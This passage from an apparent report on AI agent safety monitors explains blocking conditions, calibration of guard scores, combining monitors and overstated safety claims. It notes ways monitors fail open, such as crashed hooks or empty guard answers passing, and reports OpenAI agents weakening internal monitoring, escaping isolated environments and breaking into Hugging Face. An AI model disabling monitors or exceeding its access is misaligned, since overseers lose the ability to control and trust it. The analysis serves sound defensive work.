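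The application attached an incident number before each run. AgenticRV doesn't work out which incident a tool call belongs to. A buyer should ask who supplies that number, because an agent that chooses its own could put incident A's number on a report about incident B.

### Attempts and completed actions

The section on rule-derived monitors left open whether a trace should record a refused repair as a repair. Ferrando records the attempt but keeps it out of the sequence of completed actions. The difference matters in a run like this one:

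- the agent attempts to repair A, and the monitor refuses
- a manager approves A
- the agent attempts to repair A again

Suppose the monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests a repair without approval". The first attempt breaks that rule, and nothing later can undo the violation, so the verdict stays "violated" for the rest of the run. If the policy blocks every request while a monitor reports a violation, it will also block the second attempt, even though that attempt has valid approval, and the agent won't be able to restore the server.

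Some companies may want this behaviour, for instance if they treat any unapproved attempt as a sign of an attack. But it enforces a stricter rule than "no repair without approval". To enforce only the approval rule, the monitor has to check each proposed action against the actions already completed. If u is the sequence of completed actions, x the proposed action and L the set of permitted sequences, the monitor allows x when ux (u followed by x) is in L. In the example, it refuses the first attempt, because no approval has occurred, and allows the second. A separate audit monitor can record the violation without blocking anything.

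Resetting the monitor after each refusal, a seemingly simpler remedy, erases history that the monitor still needs. Under the rule "send no report after reading a key", a monitor that restarts after refusing one report loses its record that the agent has read a key, so it permits the next report.

### When blocking prevents harm

Ferrando proves that the completed actions will always obey a safety rule if four conditions hold:

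- Every relevant action passes through a point where the software can hold it.
- Decisions and actions happen one at a time, so the history that the monitor checked is still correct when the action runs.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every action that would break the rule, and the software waits for its answer.
- A rejection or a failure stops the action, and the adapter really carries out the block.

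The proof is short, and almost all the difficulty lies in meeting the conditions. A run with no completed actions obeys the rule. Refusing an action leaves the completed sequence unchanged, and releasing one extends it only in a permitted way, so the run continues to obey the rule.

The second condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose an approval covers a single restart, and the agent sends two restart requests at the same time. If the monitor checks both before either runs, it finds no earlier restart and permits both. An accurate, ordered log doesn't prevent this, so the software has to check and release each action as one indivisible step.

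The fourth condition may depend on a single setting. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes hooks, which are programs that users can attach to Claude Code. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can block it. But if the hook crashes or times out, the call usually continues to Claude Code's normal permission process unless the user has set `onFailure` to `block`. A hook that exits with code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, normally doesn't block the call either, although exit code 2 does. A mistyped file path can therefore disable a correct approval check and leave only an error notice. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool has succeeded, so it can't prevent the call.

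### What a threshold discards

AgenticRV can turn a learned monitor's score into a verdict by comparing the score with a threshold. This can lose information, as an example in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows. An agent is about to send an outside service a summary based on two messages. A classifier gives a 0.45 probability that the first message refers to a confidential company, and 0.25 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, both verdicts are "no" and the agent sends the summary.

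Yet the probability that at least one message refers to the company may be well above 0.5. It is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59 if the two messages are independent, and 0.70 if they never both refer to it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep the probabilities, calculate an upper limit for the whole run and apply one threshold at the end. Here the upper limit is 0.70, which leads to a refusal.

They use an upper limit because assuming independence can understate the risk. In another of their examples, an agent redacts file a, merges it with file b and sends the result outside. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction fails with probability 0.1, and file b is sensitive with probability 0.2.

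| Assumption | Chance that file a stays sensitive | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are independent | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 |
| The worst combination | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

A company that blocks at 30 per cent or more would send the file under the first calculation and block it under the second. For the same reason, running the report filter twice on the same report adds little protection. A filter that misses a reworded password once will probably miss it again.

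This method needs accurate probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't make the detectors fail more often. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads log files an attacker may have written.

### Scores on a common scale

Mozilla's any-guardrail is a software library that gives different guard models a common interface. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that this is needed because most guard models prepare inputs and interpret outputs in their own way, which makes them hard to compare. According to the documentation page *Types*, every guard returns the same kind of result, with a true-or-false field called `valid` and an optional `score`.

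Monitors report their results in different forms. A judge model may give marks from 1 to 5, which the library converts to what *Taxonomy* calls "the canonical risk axis". Microsoft's moderation service rates severity from 0 to 7, as *Azure Content Safety* describes. Some guards give no score. For example, the page for OpenAI's open model, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, lists only the verdicts "VIOLATION" and "SAFE".

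A common scale lets programs read the numbers in the same way, but it doesn't give them the same meaning. Severity measures how harmful a text is, while a classifier's probability measures how likely the text is to be harmful. Dividing a severity of 4 by 7 gives 0.57, but that doesn't mean the text has a 57 per cent chance of being harmful.

Two monitors' probabilities can also differ in meaning. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the texts to which it gives a 0.9 probability of being harmful are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general language models and four dedicated guards as content moderators on the same items, and found that all six general models were overconfident. Hu corrected each by dividing its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by a number fitted to that model. The best divisor was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. This turns a raw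 score of 0.99 into about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama.

The correction reduced calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size. It doesn't change which items a model flags or how it ranks them, so it can't repair a model that misses harmful texts. It also depends on the proportion of harmful items, which was about half in Hu's data. If only one report in 10,000 contained a secret and the filter otherwise behaved the same way, a report with a corrected score of 0.85 would have about a 0.06 per cent chance of containing one.

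Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores than another classifier. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated guard's scores were unstable across different kinds of task. A company should therefore check calibration on its own agent's reports, even if the developer has already done so on chat messages.

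Mozilla's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* allows two benchmark results to be compared only if they share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. Similar caution seems sensible for live scores. If the company has enough labelled reports to calibrate its filters, it can combine their probabilities as Solko-Breslin and colleagues do. Otherwise it should give each filter its own threshold and combine only the verdicts, though this discards some information.

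### What to do with "undecided"

For the approval monitor, "undecided" should normally mean "permit", as it does in AGENT-C. The version that handles withdrawn approvals never returns "satisfied", so requiring that verdict would block every approved repair. If the monitor returns "undecided" after taking the proposed action into account, the action doesn't break the rule.

When a learned monitor is uncertain, by contrast, a person may be able to settle the question. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that handed off the half of its cases it was least confident about. Its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent. This works only if the guard is less confident when it is wrong. In Hu's comparison, the same step reduced one model's error rate from 13.6 to 4.4 per cent but left another's at 24.7 per cent.

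Some guards rarely give scores that indicate uncertainty. In the same study of reasoning guards, 99.8 per cent of one guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold made little difference. That guard also took about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.07 seconds for the other, so it would usually return no verdict within a two-second deadline.

A missing verdict should count as an error, and for repairs and reports an error should block. Existing tools handle this in different ways:

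- According to Mozilla's *Llama Guard* page, any-guardrail marks a text as valid unless that classifier's answer contains the word "unsafe". By that rule, an empty or garbled answer counts as a pass.
- Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, has a guardrail check that also passes if the verdict is missing.
- CeSIA's *result mappers* treat a judge model's refusal to answer as a sign that the text is harmful.

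The last choice is the safest for a report filter, although it will hold back some harmless reports. Engineers can find out which behaviour their system has by making the filter return an empty answer.

### A wrong decision from three correct monitors

Suppose a manager has approved sending a report about incident A, but the agent proposes to send one about incident B. The report contains no secrets, but nobody has approved sending it. The company runs three monitors, converts their verdicts into risk numbers between 0 and 1, and blocks the action if the average reaches 0.5.

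| Monitor | Its answer | As a risk number | As a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval monitor | Violated | 1 | Reject |
| Search for stored keys | No key found | 0 | Permit |
| Learned filter for secrets | 0.2, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.2 | Permit |

The average is 0.4, so the report goes out. Each monitor applied its own rule correctly, but averaging let two good scores on secrets offset a bad score on approval. A majority vote would also release the report. Adding another accurate secret detector would make the problem worse, because a fourth score of 0 lowers the average to 0.3. Deny-overrides blocks the report because it requires only one rejection.

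False alarms also add up under deny-overrides. If ten monitors each independently reject 1 per cent of safe requests, together they will block about 10 per cent of them. The company can limit this by repeating Ferrando's test on its own monitors, using cases that cover every rule. It would switch off each monitor in turn and remove any that catches nothing the others miss.

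## Checking whether a safety claim says more than its evidence

The company's tests might show that its monitors stopped all six unsafe requests in a set of scripted runs, as Ferrando's did. If a sales page then promised that the agent "cannot take unsafe actions", that promise would go well beyond the tests, even if the tests were good.

### How claims outgrow their evidence

Five kinds of overstatement come up again and again. The table shows each one with the incident-response agent.

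| Step | What the evidence shows | What the claim says |
|---|---|---|
| From one component to the system | The approval check refuses unapproved `restart` calls | The agent can't make unapproved repairs |
| From a formal model to the world | The dispatch code satisfies the approval formula | No server changes unless a manager really wants it to |
| From tested to proved | The agent broke no rules in 500 simulated incidents | The agent never breaks the rules |
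| From observed to prevented | A monitor reports unapproved repairs within a minute | Monitoring stops unapproved repairs |
| From some workloads to all | A monitor covers the agent's work on web servers | The company monitors everything the agent does |

Writers sometimes claim more than their evidence supports, but sometimes only the reader draws the stronger conclusion. Kamath and colleagues report AGENT-C's "100% conformance" for the policies as they encoded them, so a reader who assumes that the agent obeyed every line of the original policy documents is inferring something they did not claim about behavior outside the formal model. Similarly, a reader who thinks SWE-bench Verified contains no faulty problems is treating human review as proof.

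A claim is a documented overstatement if its words go beyond the author's evidence or beyond what the same author writes elsewhere. If the words are accurate in the author's field but readers in another field would probably take them differently, the claim is only open to misreading. Showing that the wording caused harm requires separate evidence, such as a case where a customer removed another safeguard after reading the word "verified".

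### What Automated Reasoning checks prove

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which checks whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. The service is part of Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's safeguards for applications built on language models. AWS researchers described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives more detail.

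A language model first turns the policy document into a set of logical rules, M. When the chatbot answers a question, language models turn the exchange into premises P, the facts that the answer takes for granted, and a conclusion C. A solver then compares them with the rules and returns one of these results:

- VALID, if M and P together imply C
- INVALID, if M and P together imply that C is false
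- SATISFIABLE, if C could be true or false
- IMPOSSIBLE, if P contradicts M

There are separate results for text that the models can't translate, text that is too complex, and translations that disagree.

The solver can catch mistakes that are easy to miss. In one example from the paper, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The low-season fee is 75 per cent of $50, or $37.50. A 40 per cent senior discount reduces it to $22.50, a $10 processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10 per cent tax brings the total to $35.75, so the chatbot appears to be right.

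But the visitor can also buy $15 worth of park credits for $9. Using them limits the discount to 25 per cent, so the fee becomes $28.125 plus $10, or $38.125. The credits leave $23.125 to pay in cash, and adding the $9 and the tax brings the total to about $35.34, which is within the budget. The solver returns SATISFIABLE, with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and another in which they don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer when the researchers asked them to judge it.

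Only one step in this process has the support of a proof:

| Step | Who or what does it | What supports the result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the policy document into rules | A language model, with optional human review | Tests and review |
| Turn the exchange into premises and a conclusion | Several language models | Agreement between them, and measured error rates |
| Decide whether the conclusion follows | A solver | A logical proof |
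| Decide what to do with the result | The customer's own software | Whatever the customer has built |

By default, the service rejects a translation as ambiguous unless all the models agree on its meaning. This catches many errors, but the models can still make the same mistake.

AWS acknowledges these limits in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, which explains that a VALID result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. It gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the result might be VALID.

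The incident-response company would have the same problem if it used the service to enforce its approval rule. Suppose the agent writes, "A manager approved changes for incident A, so I may restart the server." The service would take the statement about the manager as a premise, and because the conclusion follows from it, the service could return VALID even if no manager had approved anything.

The service also only reports its findings. AWS says it works in "detect mode only", so the customer's software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, who works on automated reasoning at AWS, says people can "filter out unwanted hallucination" as Bedrock Guardrails does with these checks. That is true if the application discards every answer without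 a VALID result. A reader could easily mistake observation for prevention here and conclude that the service discards the answers itself.

### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's marketing is less careful than its documentation. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS says the service delivers "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which gives customers "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), contrasts the service with methods that assign probabilities to outcomes. AWS repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) and promised "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

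A proof doesn't have an accuracy of 99 per cent, so the figure must describe something other than the solver's logic. None of the three announcements defines it. The closest match is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers marked VALID / all decisions)

The researchers tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies and ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. In 10 of these, the service wrongly marked an answer VALID, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. They don't say that this is the figure in the announcements.

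By the formal-methods standard, a checker with 10 wrong approvals would not be sound. An and colleagues define their measure clearly and explain that they chose it because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of exchanges a day, want to know how likely any one exchange is to be wrongly approved. The paper's use of "sound" therefore isn't an overstatement, though readers could misread it.

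One weakness of the measure, which An and colleagues acknowledge, is that it rewards a checker for withholding approval. The table compares the service with three language models acting as judges and with a hypothetical program that never approves anything. All figures are percentages, and those for the hypothetical program come from simple arithmetic on the same data.

| Checker | Soundness as defined in the paper | Right answers approved | Approvals that were correct | Accuracy |
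|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations must agree | 99.4 | 14.9 | 94.4 | 42.4 |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 98.2 | 32.4 | 92.4 | 52.9 |
| A program that never approves | 100 | 0 | none made | 33.0 |

If the advertised 99 per cent is this measure, "accuracy" is the wrong word for it, because accuracy in the same test was 42.4 per cent. The judges scored 98.2 per cent without offering proofs, so a high score doesn't show that mathematics produced it. The service did make fewer wrong approvals than the judges, 10 against 30. That is an advantage for a bank or an airline, which may prefer to send many correct answers for review rather than let one wrong promise reach a customer.

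A VALID result is also less than 99.4 per cent certain to be right. In this test, 10 of the 179 approvals (5.6 per cent) were wrong. That share depends partly on how many of the test answers were correct. About two-thirds were, and if only half had been, the same error rates would have made about 11 per cent of the approvals wrong.

Nobody had reviewed the policy rules in that test, and review probably helps. People spent several hours correcting the rules for one airline's refund policy. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0, and the share of correct answers that were approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. But the service should have rejected only 18 of the answers, and people had used about two-thirds of the cases while correcting the rules.

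Customers can also feed the results back to the chatbot so that it revises its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9 to 46 per cent. The same checker judged the revisions, so some of the gain could come from answers that pass the check without being correct. In another experiment, An and colleagues used other methods to judge the answers after up to ten rounds. Soundness measured against those methods was 89.9 and 93.9 per cent. These methods also make mistakes and may have rejected good answers, but customers shouldn't assume that the 99.4 per cent figure applies to revised answers.

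"Mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" overstates the evidence. The guarantee covers only the solver's step, and AWS says in its documentation that the accuracy of the whole check depends on how well language models translate the text. "Provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations" is also an overstatement, because nobody has proved that the service detects them. The 99 per cent figure can't be judged this way until AWS says what it counted. There is no evidence that any customer was harmed by relying on these phrases.

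### The dispute over provably safe AI

AWS applies proof to one step of a commercial product, but some researchers want to base the safety of the most powerful AI systems on proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose running such systems only if they provably meet requirements set by people. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small, simple program can check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that enforces these requirements.

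Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a more general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with both Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

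The guarantee can be a probability. For the incident-response agent, it might be "the chance of an unapproved repair in any year is below 1 in 10,000, if the world model is accurate".

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, while people want protection from harm in the physical world. Connecting the two requires a sufficiently accurate model of the relevant part of the world and good data about its current state. Dickson doubts that either will be available for the threats that matter most, which can involve biology and human behaviour. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic is also sceptical that anyone can model physical systems well enough for proofs to guarantee safety.

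Omohundro answers that engineers don't have to model the whole world. They can design devices that are simple enough to analyse, and use cautious models that allow for more than could really happen. They can prove that a machine won't operate without the right authorisation, instead of trying to prove that a chain of events will never harm anyone. A proof about the dispatch code takes the same approach, because it covers whether a repair has a recorded approval, not whether the repair will turn out well.

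Part of this dispute is about what "provably safe" means. It can mean that a system meets a formal specification according to a stated model, or that it will not hurt anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues include the world model in their definition, and Dickson accepts that people can prove things about programs. Both sides could therefore accept the claim "we proved that this system meets specification S, assuming model W".

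Even with better wording, they would still disagree about whether anyone can build a W accurate enough for the harms that matter, and whether a machine that enforces simple limits would be enough to prevent those harms. An attacker might get the authorisation by deceiving a manager, and a limit strict enough to prevent that might make the machine useless.

Recent work on ordinary software gives some support to each side. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026), an AI agent translates a Python program, its specification and its surroundings into a formal language and searches for a proof that an established verifier can check. Lahiri tested the method on 103 correct programs and 103 faulty ones. The best version gave a verdict on 128 of the 206, and 92 per cent of those verdicts were right. Weaker models did much worse, and Lahiri thinks the ability may not have existed a year earlier.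 This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would make proofs much easier to find.

However, most of the wrong verdicts came from mistaken assumptions about the conditions in which a program runs. This supports Dickson, because half of these programs had seven lines or fewer and so ran in far simpler conditions than those of a hospital or a power grid.

In a comparison from the same study, one agent did the whole job without separate stages and "proved" 98 per cent of the correct programs and 98 per cent of the faulty ones. The verifier accepted those proofs, but a proof about a faulty program can succeed if the translation no longer represents that program, so an accepted proof can be weak evidence that the original program is correct. Lahiri's method therefore separates translation from proof search and includes safeguards that stop the agent from changing the translated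 program to make a proof easier.

*Provably Safe Systems* describes a research programme, so its title doesn't overstate evidence about an existing product. The paper doesn't claim that provably safe general AI already exists, and the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which Tegmark also helped write, doesn't support that conclusion. The paper's claim that proof is the only path to control is bolder, because it also requires showing that every alternative fails.

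### What OpenAI's monitoring covered

When a claim that uses "monitored" goes beyond its evidence, it usually overstates coverage, unlike a claim that uses "proved". A company may accurately describe how it monitors some models or tasks, and readers assume that it monitors the rest too.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The system monitors for misalignment, which here means behaviour the company does not intend, such as deception or unauthorised action. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* adds that OpenAI had not previously required this monitoring for models equivalent to GPT-6 Luna.

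On 29 October, OpenAI described the coverage in more detail. As Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, the company acknowledged a gap in July, when its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations that had no active misalignment monitors. OpenAI has since expanded the system:

| Workload | Coverage at the end of October 2026 |
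|---|---|
| Models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools |
| Models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most workloads |
| Internal use of the coding agent Codex | All traffic |
| Use by customers | Part of it, with adjustments |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* summarises this as monitoring of "all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations". That is accurate if "frontier" means models at least as capable as Astra, but a reader who also counts slightly weaker models as frontier would overestimate the coverage.

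Even with full coverage, some runs get more scrutiny than others. Probes on the model's activations check the traffic first. A second model reads whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest, and further investigation follows if needed. For most unflagged traffic, "monitored" therefore means a probe gave it a low score. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

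The July gap doesn't contradict any public claim mentioned in these accounts. OpenAI's earlier figures of tens of millions of monitored runs were for its internal coding agents and did not cover cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who took them to cover all of OpenAI's agents would have misread them. There is no evidence that the word "monitoring" caused the gap or led anyone at OpenAI to overlook it.

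The press changed OpenAI's terms. The Straits Times quotes OpenAI as writing of "monitoring safeguards", while TechRadar wrote that agents had turned off their "guardrails". A monitor is a guardrail under the broadest definitions, but many readers would picture a barrier that blocks harmful actions, and the reports describe a system for detecting misbehaviour. TechRadar's summary also overstates what its own article supports. It claims that OpenAI was not monitoring the models involved because they were less capable, but the article mentions only an exemption for models equivalent to Luna and doesn't say that either agent's model belonged to that group.

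OpenAI also replayed the July activity with its current monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is evidence that the current monitors would have detected the problem early. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have prevented the break-in, because that depends on what people would have done after the alert. OpenAI ran the test itself, and no independent check has appeared. It also already knew the incident in detail, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

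A real case from September is better evidence on the response. When a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This gave people a chance to limit what the model did next, although the monitors hadn't stopped it from reaching the internet.

### Rewriting a claim

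Most overstatements disappear when the writer answers six questions:

1. **Object:** Which program, model or component did someone check?
2. **Property:** What condition did they check, in words specific enough that a trace or test case could break it?
3. **Scope:** Which inputs, workloads, versions and dates does the result cover?
4. **Method:** Did they use a proof, a test, human review or a model's judgment? For a monitor or guardrail, can it block an action?
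5. **Assumptions:** What has to be true of everything outside the object?
6. **Remaining error:** How often did it fail, and what could it not have detected?

Lahiri sets a good example, even though the method has "verification" in its name. He writes that it "should not be construed as end-to-end formal verification" and calls it "formal program reasoning" instead. He lists what nobody has formally established, including the meaning of the source language, the description of the program's environment and the accuracy of the translations. He also reports how often the verdicts are right.

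AWS could describe its service in the same way without hiding its strengths:

The service uses language models to translate a policy and an answer into logic, and a solver then proves whether the translated answer follows from the translated policy. In 1,689 test decisions with unreviewed policies, the service approved 10 of 558 answers that it should have rejected and 169 of 1,131 correct ones. It doesn't check facts that the policy has no variable for, and it reports problems without blocking them.

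The incident-response company originally claimed that the agent "follows a specification, is monitored, sits behind guardrails and has been verified". Suppose it has proved that its dispatch code follows the approval rule, and has tested its report filter on the 1,000 reports from the earlier example. To check its claim, it would answer the six questions separately for each rule.

| | Approval rule | Secrets in reports |
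|---|---|---|
| **Object** | The code that dispatches repairs | The learned filter on outgoing reports |
| **Property** | No repair without a current approval for that incident | No report that contains a password or key leaves the team |
| **Scope** | Every possible sequence of requests to this version of the code | Reports similar to the 1,000 in the test |
| **Method** | Proof; the code can block a repair | Test; the filter can block a report |
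| **Assumptions** | The register is correct, and the agent has no other way to change a server | Every report passes through the filter, and the software waits for its answer |
| **Remaining error** | None within the model; mistaken approvals and faults outside the code remain possible | It missed 1 of 10 reports with secrets and flagged 20 of 990 clean ones |

The test behind the last cell included only ten secrets, so the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The company should test the filter on more reports that contain secrets before it advertises a rate.

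"Monitored" needs its own answer. Suppose the company records every tool call and a person reads the alerts on the next working day. The whole claim then becomes:

> We proved that our dispatch code refuses any repair without a current approval for that incident. The proof assumes that the approval register is correct and that the agent has no other way to change a server. A learned filter checks each report before it leaves and can block it. In a test, it missed 1 of 10 reports that contained secrets, but 10 reports are too few to give a reliable rate. We also record every tool call and review alerts the next working day, so this review can't stop an action.

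If the company needs a short version for a sales page, it could write "We proved the approval check in our dispatch code and tested our filter for secrets." This leaves out the assumptions and error rates, which the company would have to publish elsewhere. But it names both components and the method used on each, so a customer knows what to ask about.
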